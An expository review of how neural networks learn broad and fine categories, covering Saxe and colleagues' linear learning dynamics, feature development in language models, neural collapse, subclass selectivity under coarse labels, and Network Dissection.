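Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and the actual properties. If each correction is small, only the average over many examples matters, and a table $\Sigma$ with one row per property and one column per item contains everything relevant. A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, splits this table into simpler patterns:

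$$\Sigma = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u^\alpha (v^\alpha)^T$$

Each term of the sum is a mode. The list $v^\alpha$ gives every item a number, for example positive for animals and negative for plants. The list $u^\alpha$ does the same for properties, so "can move" gets a positive number and "has roots" a negative one. The singular value $s_\alpha$ is the mode's strength, meaning how much of the table it accounts for.

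Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, had already shown that, from suitable starting weights, each mode grows without affecting the others. Take a mode of strength $s$. Let $p$ be its weight from the input to the hidden layer, $q$ its weight from there to the output, and $m = pq$ their product. The network has learned the mode when $m$ reaches $s$. The weights change according to

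$$\tau \frac{dp}{dt} = q\,(s - m) \qquad\qquad \tau \frac{dq}{dt} = p\,(s - m)$$

where $t$ counts passes through the data and $\tau$ is one divided by the learning rate. Each weight grows in proportion to the other weight and to what is still missing. If $p$ and $q$ start out equal, the product follows

$$\tau \frac{dm}{dt} = 2m\,(s - m)$$

and the solution, for a starting value $m_0$, is an S-shaped curve:

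$$m(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/m_0}$$

While $m$ is tiny, almost nothing seems to happen, although $m$ is growing exponentially at a rate proportional to $s$. Then it rises quickly and levels off at $s$. The time it takes to get from a small value $\epsilon$ to within $\epsilon$ of $s$ is about

$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s}\,\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon}$$

The logarithm changes slowly, so the learning time is roughly inversely proportional to the strength of the mode.

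In simulations, these curves also closely fit two less idealised cases: linear networks with ordinary small random weights, and a network with a nonlinear hidden layer trained on 32 items arranged in a five-level tree. Saxe and colleagues warned that the fit to the nonlinear network was "likely to be problem dependent".

### Two breeds and two vehicles

Suppose the items are a beagle, a poodle, a car and a lorry. The two dogs share $k$ properties, the two vehicles share $k$ others, and each item also has one property of its own. The table $\Sigma$ has four modes:

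| Mode | Beagle | Poodle | Car | Lorry | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items together | + | + | + | + | $\sqrt{2k+1}$ |
| Dogs against vehicles | + | + | − | − | $\sqrt{2k+1}$ |
| Beagle against poodle | + | − | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car against lorry | 0 | 0 | + | − | 1 |

Adding the columns for the two dogs, subtracting those for the two vehicles, and halving the result gives a list with 1 or −1 for each of the $2k$ shared properties and ½ or −½ for each of the four others. The length of this list, $\sqrt{2k \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot \tfrac14} = \sqrt{2k+1}$, is the strength of the dogs-against-vehicles mode. Subtracting the poodle's column from the beagle's cancels the shared properties, so only the two breeds' own properties contribute to the strength of the beagle-against-poodle mode.

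With $k = 4$, the broad mode has strength 3, so the network should learn it about three times as fast as the fine ones. The logarithm lowers this ratio slightly, to 2.6 for $\epsilon = 0.001$, where the formula gives $2.7\tau$ for the broad mode and $6.9\tau$ for the fine ones. The table below shows how much of each mode the network has learned at different times if $m$ starts at 0.001. The last column is for a shallow network, whose weights run directly from items to properties.

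| Time, in units of $\tau$ | Dogs against vehicles | Beagle against poodle | Shallow network, either mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 1% | 63% |
| 2 | 98% | 5% | 86% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% | 95% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 99% |

At time 2 the network has learned almost everything that dogs share and that vehicles share, but almost nothing about how breeds differ. Given the beagle as input, it outputs 0.98 for each property that dogs share, 0.52 for the beagle's own property and 0.47 for the poodle's, in effect describing an average dog. The output for the poodle's property was close to zero when training began and will return there by the end, so this prediction gets worse before it gets better. Saxe and colleagues found the same rise and fall in the prediction that a salmon can fly, and compared it to children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones.

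The shallow network has no such stage. There is only one weight per mode, and it grows in proportion to what is missing:

$$m(t) = s\,(1 - e^{-t/\tau}) + m_0\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

In the shallower network, the strength $s$ sets the curve's final value but not how quickly the curve approaches it. In the deeper network, a mode's weight has to grow in two layers that start near zero, and it grows faster for a stronger mode. The broad-to-fine order therefore comes from depth combined with the data.

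### When the broad mode loses its lead

Broad modes are stronger in the example because the shared properties count once for every item that has them. The equations have no term for breadth itself. If a hundred breeds shared the four dog properties, the mode for dogs would have a strength of $\sqrt{401}$, or about 20, compared with 1 for differences between breeds. If there were only two breeds but each had 32 properties of its own, the broad mode would be only about 12 percent stronger than the fine ones.

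Saxe and colleagues also found cases where the order reverses. This requires the members of a group to have opposite values on more properties than they share, so that their similarity is negative. The differences between members then form the stronger modes, and the network learns them first.

Some groups are too weak for the network to learn at all. For separate categories hidden in random noise, Saxe and colleagues derived a threshold that depends on the number of items in the category, the number of properties that mark it, and how reliably they mark it. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, with each marking property present in every member of its category and in half of the other items. A category of 40 items with 40 marking properties would then be above the threshold, and one of 30 items with 40 marking properties would be just below it.

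In an image classifier with a separate label for each breed, the correct outputs for beagles and poodles have nothing in common. In the example, this means $k = 0$ and equal strength for every mode. If the network still learns to separate dogs as a group first, the reason must be that dogs look alike in the photographs. The exact solution omits this similarity because it treats the inputs as uncorrelated. With correlated inputs, even a shallow network learns some directions faster than others, so the theory is only a rough guide to image classifiers.

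### One network with a dog unit, another with a beagle unit

The theory predicts when the network can distinguish beagles from poodles. It doesn't predict that any unit will respond to beagles. If one rotates the hidden layer's activations, replacing each unit with a mixture of units, and undoes the rotation in $W^2$, the outputs stay the same. For any rotation $R$,

$$W^2 W^1 = (W^2 R^{-1})(R\,W^1)$$

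The random starting weights determine which rotation a network ends up with. In the example, after training, an item's activation along a mode is the item's number in $v$ multiplied by the square root of the mode's strength. The table compares two networks with identical outputs. In the first, the dogs-against-vehicles mode and the beagle-against-poodle mode each have their own unit. The second is the first rotated by 45 degrees.

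| | Beagle | Poodle | Car | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network, unit A | 0.87 | 0.87 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| First network, unit B | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Second network, unit A | 1.11 | 0.11 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Second network, unit B | 0.11 | 1.11 | −0.61 | −0.61 |

A search for selective units would find a dog unit in the first network, and a beagle unit and a poodle unit in the second. Yet both networks learned the same things in the same order. They share the set of directions, and with it the similarities between items. In simulations by Saxe and colleagues, pairs of networks that started from small random weights ended up with different units but nearly identical similarities between items. With large starting weights, the similarities differed too.

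### What on-off switching adds

This freedom to rotate depends on linearity. Most image networks pass each unit separately through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero, so mixing the units changes what the network computes. This may be one reason rotating AlexNet's activations made its units match labelled concepts less well.

For any one input, a ReLU unit is either off or acts linearly. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, used this to treat a ReLU network as a set of linear pathways with switches. Each pathway learns modes as in the linear theory, but only from the inputs that switch it on. In their task, the network received an item and one of three contexts. Some of the item's properties applied in every context, and others in only one.

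The trained network had no context-specific units, although a separate group of units for each context would be the obvious solution. Its behaviour matched that of four pathways, one always on and the other three each on in two of the three contexts. Each of these three also produced some properties that were wrong for the context, and the other pathways cancelled them.

Units shared in this way learn faster. Removing items or properties from a table never raises its largest singular value and usually lowers it, so a pathway that receives less data learns its strongest mode no faster and usually more slowly. In the example with two breeds, a unit that is on for both dogs learns about a third faster than one that is on only for beagles. The shared unit can learn a mode of strength 3, while the beagle unit has a single column with five properties, so its mode has strength $\sqrt5$, or about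 2.2.

Jarvis and colleagues proved that, for their task, the shared arrangement learns faster than any other that a network with one hidden layer could implement. The proof left two candidates, which they compared by simulation. The arrangement with one pathway per context learned more slowly, and its errors during training didn't match those of the real network. In tasks with four and five contexts, each of the switching pathways was on in every context but one. Pathways were still shared when the network had a second hidden layer, although training then varied more from run to run.

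Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity, meaning that a unit responds to combinations of variables rather than to one. Someone who inspected such a unit might well call it polysemantic, even though it has a regular role. The analysis gives some information about single units, which the linear theory couldn't. Its main weakness, as Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge, is that it helps only when a few pathways are enough to describe the network. Thousands of pathways would be as hard to interpret as the units. The theory also doesn't determine how the modes are divided among the units within each pathway.

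### Animals and plants in a small transformer

Next-word prediction is closer to the original theory than image classification, because words that follow the same contexts in effect share properties. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, trained a two-layer transformer on sentences of the form "The organism that hunts in groups is the wolf". After 20 passes through the data, the model distinguished contexts that fit any animal from those that fit any plant. It learned narrower contexts, such as living in water or reproducing with pollen, between passes 40 and 200.

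Another model was trained on two common classes and two rare ones, with no hierarchy among them. It separated the common classes by step 13, began to recognise the rare ones around step 30, and distinguished the rare ones from each other by step 55. Differences in class frequency can therefore also produce early and late stages of learning, and a network might learn a common breed before a rare broader group.

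Zhao and Thrampoulidis's mathematical argument assumes a squared error, while language models normally train on a different measure called cross-entropy. In larger samples of text, most single modes did not correspond to anything a person would name. Recognisable groups such as past-tense verbs appeared only when they combined five to seven modes. A category that people find natural may therefore not correspond to any single unit or mode.

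### Class selectivity in the first epochs of ResNet-50

The most detailed record for real image networks is of class selectivity. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the data). After each epoch, they calculated the class selectivity index of every unit they studied. The network has four successive modules, numbered 4 to 7.

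Average selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch. It then fell over the next three to five epochs in modules 4 to 6 and settled at a lower level, but it stayed high in module 7, just before the output.

To see whether the selective units mattered, Ranadive and colleagues switched units off in order of selectivity, starting with the most selective. In modules 4 and 6 this reduced accuracy more in early epochs than in later ones. Module 5 showed the trend less clearly. Yet in these modules, switching off random units did more damage at every stage of training. Only in module 7 did the most selective units matter more than random ones, and there they did so throughout. The selective units of the earlier modules were therefore more important in early training than later, but never more important than average. (What ablation shows in fully trained networks is a separate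 question.)

Ranadive and colleagues also added a penalty that kept selectivity low in modules 4 to 6. A strong penalty clearly reduced the network's accuracy when it was applied from the start of training, but accuracy was nearly normal when the same penalty began after just one epoch. They concluded that the early burst of selectivity is necessary for successful training. This evidence is weaker than it looks because strongly raising selectivity during the first four epochs also did harm, so part of the damage may come from any strong interference at a sensitive time.

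They tentatively suggest that the network is close to linear at first, so early layers learn crude shortcuts to the answer and later layers pass them on. To support this, they found that the activations of early and late modules were much more similar in the first few epochs than afterwards. Similarity between layers is only indirect evidence of linearity, but if the early phase is nearly linear, the theory of Saxe and colleagues should fit best there.

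The early peak in the class selectivity index does not necessarily contradict that theory, because a unit that responds equally to every dog breed also has a high index. The early rise could come from units for broad groups, units for single classes, or a mixture. Comparing responses to each breed with responses to the other breeds after every epoch would show which. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) cite their earlier work on convolutional and transformer image networks, in which broadly firing units came first, then units for categories, and finally units for single classes, an order that agrees with the theory.

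### From single tokens to groups in language models

Some features of language models seem to develop in the opposite direction. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) compared checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one set of latents for several checkpoints at once. If the same latent appears at two checkpoints, researchers can compare how much it matters at each.

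They measured this on sentences where the verb has to agree with its subject. For each latent, they estimated how much switching it off would lower the model's preference for the correct verb, then expressed the effect at each checkpoint as a share of the total. The table shows five latents from the middle layer of the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B after it had trained on 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens.

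| What the latent responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The latents that mattered early mostly responded to specific tokens, and those that mattered later responded to grammatical groups. This change continued after accuracy had levelled off. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, some early latents worked in only one language, such as one that detected the main verb in English sentences. Later latents more often covered several languages. However, a latent for relative pronouns such as "that" and "que" was already multilingual at the earliest checkpoint, and it was about equally important at all three checkpoints.

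Bayazit and colleagues described only the ten latents with the largest effects on the task at each checkpoint. They acknowledge that the descriptions are partly subjective and that latents from early checkpoints are often hard to interpret. But Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, found a similar order without choosing a task. They trained sparse autoencoders on successive checkpoints, mainly of Pythia-410M, starting each one from the weights of the one before. Some latents responded mostly to one token, such as "century", and others to related tokens, such as "authentication" and "getRole()", which both concern user access.

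To measure when a latent forms, Xu and colleagues took the 25 inputs that activated it most at the end of training. They then calculated how similar the model's activations for those inputs were at earlier checkpoints, compared with randomly chosen inputs. The similarity was high from the first checkpoint for latents that respond to one token, but started lower and rose gradually for latents that respond to a concept.

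### Whether the two orders conflict

The first checkpoint of Xu and colleagues is an untrained model with random weights. A latent for "century" can already exist there because every occurrence of "century" enters the model as the same list of numbers, which even random weights turn into similar activations. The items in the network of Saxe and colleagues are also distinct from the start, since each has its own input unit. Their theory concerns which items training groups together, and a language model that starts with separate tokens and groups them later is doing the same kind of thing. The crosscoder results don't test whether the language model forms large groups before small ones.

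A second reason to expect token detectors early is that the strongest patterns in text can be specific sequences of tokens rather than broad categories. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) uses singular value decomposition to break a large collection of text into patterns called modes. A single sequence of tokens often dominates a strong mode, and many modes involve newlines and punctuation. If models learn strong modes first, they should learn such patterns before they learn much about animals. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports a result consistent with this. In the first phase of training, models' predictions increasingly follow how common each word is and how close its meaning is to the context, while the influence of specific five-word sequences doesn't grow.

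"Hierarchy" can also refer to parts and wholes. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes a text-generating model whose output stays coherent over increasingly long stretches as training continues. In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026), models trained on artificial languages learn shallow syntax early and deeply nested structure later, with a sharp drop in error each time. In both cases, the smaller pieces come first. But learning words before sentences doesn't imply learning breeds before the category "dog", because a word is a part of a sentence, whereas a beagle is a kind of dog.

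Stecher and colleagues use "broad" in another sense, to describe a latent that fires on many different tokens. They followed latents through the training of two Pythia models. In the smaller model, 43 percent of the broadest quarter of latents at step 1,000 lasted until the end of training, compared with 0.6 percent of the narrowest quarter. As training continued, more and more narrow latents fired only where one of about fifty persistent latents also fired. By the end, these persistent latents and the ones nested under them made up 64 percent of all active latents.

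This is mostly not a case of broad categories dividing into narrower ones. One of the persistent latents responds to words that open a sentence, such as "However" and "If". Stecher and colleagues found that only three of the latents nested under it were real specialisations of it. The others were nested there because they happened to fire in the same places. The survival figures may also favour broad latents, because a latent counted as alive only if it fired on at least 0.5 percent of the sampled tokens, and a narrow one can easily fall below that.

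The crosscoder results come closest to conflicting with this pattern, because a latent for "woman" mattered before one for plural nouns for people. The member came before the group if the early latent represents the concept of a woman, but it may only detect the token, as latents can before training starts. A latent that also responded to "lady" and "femme" would be better evidence for the concept. Zhao and Thrampoulidis's small transformer offers a cleaner comparison because its broad and narrow groups consist of the same words, and the broad groups came first.

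## How labels and training data set the level of detail

If every photograph of a dog is labeled only "dog" during training, the network can reach a perfect score without telling breeds apart. In experiments, image networks trained on broad labels often still separate some of the finer groups, occasionally in single units. How well they separate them depends mainly on how different the groups look and on which layer one examines.

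### What a broad label leaves open

Image classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which for one photograph is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, split this quantity into two parts. For a photograph of a beagle,

$$-\log p(\text{beagle}) = -\log p(\text{dog}) - \log \frac{p(\text{beagle})}{p(\text{dog})}$$

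where $p(\text{dog})$ is the sum of the probabilities of all the breeds. If the network gives 0.3 to "beagle", 0.5 to "poodle" and 0.2 to "car", the first term is 0.22 and the second is 0.98. Training on breed labels reduces both terms. Training on the label "dog" reduces only the first, which depends on how well the network recognises dogs and not on whether it can tell which dog it is looking at. Broad labels therefore neither directly reward nor directly penalise a separation of breeds.

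### A rocket unit without a rocket label

Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer tested whether networks trained only on broad labels develop units selective for subclasses. They used CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes, grouped into 20 superclasses of five. The superclass "flowers", for example, covers orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips. They trained convolutional networks on the superclass labels alone, then used their index to compare a unit's response to a subclass with its response to the rest of the superclass.

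In one network with a test accuracy of 82 percent, the most selective unit for each of the 100 subclasses was identified, and some were followed through training. The unit for rockets gradually separated them from the rest of their superclass, as if the network had been trained with a rocket label. The unit for rays, the flat fish, did the same less clearly. Its selectivity was the median among the subclasses, and very few subclasses had a unit nearly as selective as the one for rockets.

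The rocket unit may respond to tall shapes or open sky rather than to rockets as such. Such a unit would score well because the other members of the superclass are lawn-mowers, streetcars, tanks and tractors. It might respond just as strongly to skyscrapers, which the index leaves out. The result still shows that a single unit can make a distinction that the labels did not require.

The index tended to rise with depth, so these distinctions are not confined to early layers, which detect general features like edges and colours. The index rose mainly in the first few epochs, at the same time as accuracy on the training images, which suggests that learning the broad labels helps to produce the finer distinctions.

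Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer found that networks that separated subclasses better also classified new images better. They trained more than 500 networks on three combinations of dataset and architecture, 192 of them on the CIFAR-100 superclasses. They varied eight settings, including the learning rate, the depth and the use of altered copies of the training images. Most networks fitted their training images almost perfectly but differed widely in test accuracy.

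The researchers compared the ranking by index with the ranking by test accuracy using Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. They calculated it for each setting and averaged the results so that no single setting could dominate. The coefficient was 0.71 when the index used the 30 most selective units for each subclass, which corresponds to agreement on about 85 percent of pairs. It was still 0.69 with only the single most selective unit per subclass. The best of the competing measures, which track how sensitive a network's error is to small changes in its weights, reached 0.47.

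This doesn't prove that separating subclasses improves accuracy. Adding altered copies of the training images, for example, could improve separation and accuracy independently. Carbonnelle (2022), in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior*, acknowledged that the case for a causal link still relied on correlations and informal arguments.

### Neural collapse

A well-known finding seems to contradict these results. Late in training, the activations in a classifier's last hidden layer tend to depend only on the label, a phenomenon known as neural collapse. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) describes the ideal form, for classes of equal size. All images with the same label produce identical activations. If one measures each class's activations from the overall average, the classes lie equally far from the centre and at equal angles to one another. For $K$ labels,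 the cosine of that angle is

$$-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

which gives about 104 degrees for five labels and almost exactly a right angle for a thousand. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) takes this to mean that the network suppresses all other information within a class. If so, a network trained on the label "dog" would produce the same last-layer activations for a beagle and a poodle, and no unit or direction there could separate them.

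Real networks only approach this state. *Neural Collapse by Design* notes that the state minimises cross-entropy for balanced classes but that standard training does not enforce it. A small remaining difference between subclasses can still be very consistent. Suppose a unit's average activation is 10.2 for beagles, 10.0 for other dogs and 0 for everything else, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each group of dogs. The difference between the two groups of dogs is tiny compared with the gap between dogs and everything else, but the within-superclass index is 0.2 divided by 0.1, or 2. A threshold at 10.1 would correctly classify about 98 percent of the dogs as beagles or other dogs.

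Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer's networks showed a similar pattern. In the layer just before the output, the spread within each class fell sharply relative to the spread over the whole dataset. The within-superclass index, which compares each subclass only with others in the same superclass, did not drop this way.

### Ten classes recovered from five labels

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested directly whether the remaining variation contains the finer classes. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a similar collection, into five pairs of unrelated classes: airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on the five merged labels until its last layer showed the usual signs of collapse.

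For each of the five merged labels, the researchers reduced the last-layer activations to two dimensions and split the points into two clusters with a standard algorithm, without using the original labels. They then trained a linear classifier on the network's activations to predict which of the ten clusters an image belonged to. After they matched each cluster to the original class that fitted best, the classifier was right on more than 93 percent of new images, close to the accuracy of the same network trained on all ten labels. The clusters were still visible after 1,000 epochs.

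A linear classifier computes one weighted combination of units for each class, so the last layer must contain directions that separate airplanes from dogs. The experiment doesn't show that any single unit is selective for airplanes, because the clusters would remain after a rotation that replaced every unit with a mixture of units. The evidence about single units comes from Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer's index.

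Yang and colleagues also gave the algorithm the number of clusters. The task would be harder for someone who did not know that each label covered two classes. The finer structure did not appear in VGG, an older type of image network, and its strength in other networks depended on the training settings.

The choice of unrelated pairs matters too. To separate "airplane or dog" from "deer or truck", a network has to distinguish dogs from deer and airplanes from trucks. The features it needs for this also distinguish dogs from airplanes, so it is not very surprising that the network still distinguishes the original classes. Pirovano and colleagues found a related effect when they compared training with broad and fine labels on the same broad task. Fine labels never improved accuracy at separating animals from vehicles, but they consistently improved accuracy at separating cats and trucks from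 dogs and cars, because the fine and broad tasks then required mostly the same boundaries.

Yang and colleagues repeated their experiment with the natural superclasses of CIFAR-100, and the finer structure was weaker. In one superclass of vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together but separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters were also mixed, while the other invertebrates in their superclass were easier to tell apart. The subclasses separated much better when the researchers merged the 100 classes at random. This suggests that a network trained on the label "dog" is more likely to separate greyhounds from pugs than to separate two breeds of spaniel.

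### Why units pick out part of a class

Fine groups within a label can survive because their inputs differ and the loss does not require the network to remove every difference before the last layer. Yang and colleagues proved a version of this for a small network with one hidden layer, trained on inputs from four clusters, two for each label. Under restrictive conditions on the data and starting weights, and after a suitable amount of training, hidden activations were much closer together for two inputs from the same cluster than for two from different clusters with the same label. The weights had aligned more with the cluster centres than with the noise in individual examples.

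That result concerns distances and doesn't explain why a single unit would become selective for one cluster. Carbonnelle looked for a mechanism in another network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units. The artificial data had two labels, each with 15 clusters of noisy patterns. Carbonnelle recorded each unit's average value for every cluster before the ReLU step.

In the ten most influential of the 50 recorded units, clusters with the same label moved apart. The clusters with the highest values rose further, and those with the lowest values fell. Some units eventually separated clusters with the same label more strongly than clusters with different labels. The thesis calls this pattern "winner-take-most".

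The unit's falling activation on the weaker clusters is puzzling because a higher activation would have helped the network classify their examples correctly. Carbonnelle suggests that the cause is noisy examples that resemble those with the opposite label. These have little influence at first, but once the network classifies the ordinary examples correctly, much of the remaining error comes from the noisy ones. The resulting corrections can push the unit's response to a whole cluster in the wrong direction. Only inputs that activate a ReLU unit contribute to its corrections, so a cluster can offset this push only if it activates the unit often. Other units start with different random weights and respond to the clusters that no longer activate this one.

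When Carbonnelle removed the ReLU step, left only one hidden unit or reduced the noise, the pattern disappeared, as this explanation predicts. The pattern also appeared in a network trained to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. In a network with five hidden layers, some units separated one cluster from all other inputs, which is closer to a true beagle unit. But these networks are all small, and nobody has shown that the rocket unit formed the same way.

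### Fine labels can weaken broad groups

Neural collapse has a different effect when the labels are fine-grained. If a network trained on ImageNet's thousand classes collapsed completely, its representation of a beagle would be as far from that of a poodle as from that of a lorry. Adding up the directions for all the breeds would still give a direction for "dog". But the same method would work equally well for any hundred classes chosen at random, so the arrangement would not distinguish dogs as a natural group.

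In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) compared distances between ImageNet classes inside networks with distances in WordNet. Early in training, the networks' groupings agreed with WordNet's. Late in training, the relations between classes faded from the last layer, as neural collapse predicts. Training on dog breeds may therefore first produce a prominent dog group and then make it less prominent.

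Training on broad labels has the opposite effect. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks from scratch on ImageNet photographs, using only 2 to 64 labels in total. They created the labels by dividing the photographs in half along the direction of greatest variation in an already trained network's activations, then along the next direction, and so on. They also trained networks of the same design on the original thousand labels.

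A network trained on four broad labels placed the four groups in separate regions, whereas the groups overlapped in the thousand-class network that had supplied the labels. Broad training did more than remove detail from the fine-grained representation. When Mehta and Bonner kept only the strongest directions of a thousand-class network, they did not reproduce the match with brain activity they had found for broadly trained networks.

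They also compared the networks with people's judgments about which of three pictures was the odd one out. A network trained on eight broad labels matched these judgments better than the thousand-class network did for 82 percent of 1,854 kinds of object. Like people, it clearly separated broad groups such as animals, food and vehicles. The eight classes were based on CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions, which could explain part of this advantage. But training on eight handmade classes, based on whether an object is natural, whether it is small and whether it is usually found indoors, also gave a better match than training on the thousand classes, though by a smaller margin.

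These comparisons measure distances between images, not the selectivity of units. They also don't test whether a network trained on eight labels can still tell breeds apart. Mehta and Bonner expect recognising fine categories to require further learning.

### Training without category labels

Self-supervised networks train on photographs without category labels. In contrastive learning, a common method, the network learns to produce similar activations for two altered copies of the same photograph and different activations for different photographs. This rewards fine distinctions, since even photographs of two beagles count as different, but broad groups also form. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks and Human* (2025) found that clusters in such networks matched human-assigned categories nearly as well as clusters in networks trained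 on labels did. *Exploring internal representation of self-supervised networks* (2025) likewise found relations between categories that resemble those in human judgments.

Training without labels is not enough by itself. The first of these papers found a poor match for masked autoencoders, which learn without labels by filling in hidden parts of a picture. This may be because filling in a patch of fur depends more on the surrounding texture than on the kind of animal.

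Training on labels unrelated to the images can make a property harder to read from a network's features. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) examined how well networks separate different kinds of quantity, although their training labels did not include quantity. Ordinary labels and self-supervision each improved the separation by a similar amount. Training on shuffled labels reduced it below the level of an untrained network.

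Yang and colleagues saw a milder effect when they randomly split each CIFAR-10 class into two labels. The activations first formed ten clusters that matched the real classes, then moved towards twenty that matched the labels. The ten-class pattern was weaker by the end but still present.

Very fine labels do not always erase variation within a class. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a network trained to match photographs of organisms with their taxonomic names. Differences in appearance within a species survived along directions at right angles to those that separate species. The paper attributes this partly to comparing images with representations of the written names, and partly to having far more classes than the 768 dimensions available. The usual theory of how variation within a class disappears, known as collapse, assumes more dimensions than classes.

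### Captions and the number of selective units

Captions provide another kind of grouping. A caption may mention the breed, the animal, the place or the action, and words can link things that look nothing alike. For example, CLIP groups swimming pools with billiards.

Lu and Wang (2025), in *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks*, measured how language affects single units. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further to classify the images and, at the same time, predict 768 numbers representing the meaning of an automatically generated caption. The network's accuracy on ImageNet stayed almost the same, at about 76 percent.

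Lu and Wang then showed both versions pictures of faces, bodies, places and words, along with scrambled images. They counted a unit as selective if it responded significantly more to one category than to each of the others. They used half the pictures to find these units and the other half to measure their selectivity. They counted each position in a channel's grid separately, so the percentages below are of positions in a late layer, not whole channels.

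| Preferred category | Original network | With caption training |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 2.01% | 7.01% |
| Bodies | 1.27% | 5.34% |
| Places | 0.80% | 3.09% |
| Words | 1.23% | 6.32% |

The network trained with captions had about 3.5 to 5 times as many selective units, depending on the category. But their average selectivity was lower, as measured with an index of the same form as the class selectivity index. CLIP also had more selective units with lower selectivity. Lu and Wang conclude that language spreads category information over more units and makes each of them respond more broadly.

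The wider spread fits the counts well, but the average could also be lower because new, less selective units pass the test. Suppose two units with an index of 0.5 pass before caption training. If they keep that index and five new units with an index of 0.2 also pass afterwards, the average falls from 0.5 to 0.29, although no unit has become less selective. Distinguishing this from broader responses would require following the same units through caption training.

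The comparison also does not fully isolate the effect of language. The original network was not trained for an equivalent extra period without captions, and CLIP was trained on different images. None of the four categories contains another, so the lower index cannot show whether units switched from responding to a subclass to responding to its superclass. Testing the units on beagles, other dogs and other animals before and after caption training could show this.

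## What single units in image networks respond to, and whether it matters

An image network can have thousands of units, far too many to study one by one. Network Dissection, an automatic method from 2017, labels each unit that matches a known concept. It found units that respond to dogs, lamps, airplanes and many other things. Researchers have disagreed about whether a network needs such units, partly because they measured different kinds of damage from removing them.

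### How Network Dissection names a unit

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, built the method around Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to parts, objects and whole scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. For each unit, the procedure is:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's grid of activations.
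2. Find the threshold that only 0.5 percent of all grid positions in the collection exceed.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, compute the intersection over union of the marked pixels and the pixels labelled with the concept.
5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest score, and count it as a detector if that score is above 0.04.

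A threshold score of 0.04 is low. At that score, if a concept covers as many pixels as the unit marks, only about 8 percent of the marked pixels show the concept. That is well above the 0.5 percent expected by chance, but most of what activates such a "detector" is something else. The best units score much higher. On their project page, Bau and colleagues list dog units with scores of 0.216 in ResNet-152, 0.203 in GoogLeNet and 0.205 in VGG-16. By the same calculation, about a third of the pixels that these units mark show a dog. All three networks had learned to classify scenes from labels that did not include dogs.

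The fixed threshold disadvantages concepts that fill large parts of many images. A concept that covers an eighth of all pixels can't score above 0.04 against a unit that marks 0.5 percent of them, even if every marked pixel shows it. A unit's label also depends on the list of concepts. If the list contains "dog" but no breeds, a unit that responds to beagles can at best be labeled "dog".

### Detectors by layer and kind

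Colours and textures dominate the early layers, and objects dominate the later ones. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the extended version of the original paper, gives counts for AlexNet trained on scenes, based on human judgements rather than the automatic method. Raters wrote a short description of each unit from the image patches that activated it most, and other raters checked the description. The table shows how many units had descriptions that were judged valid.

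| Kind of description | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
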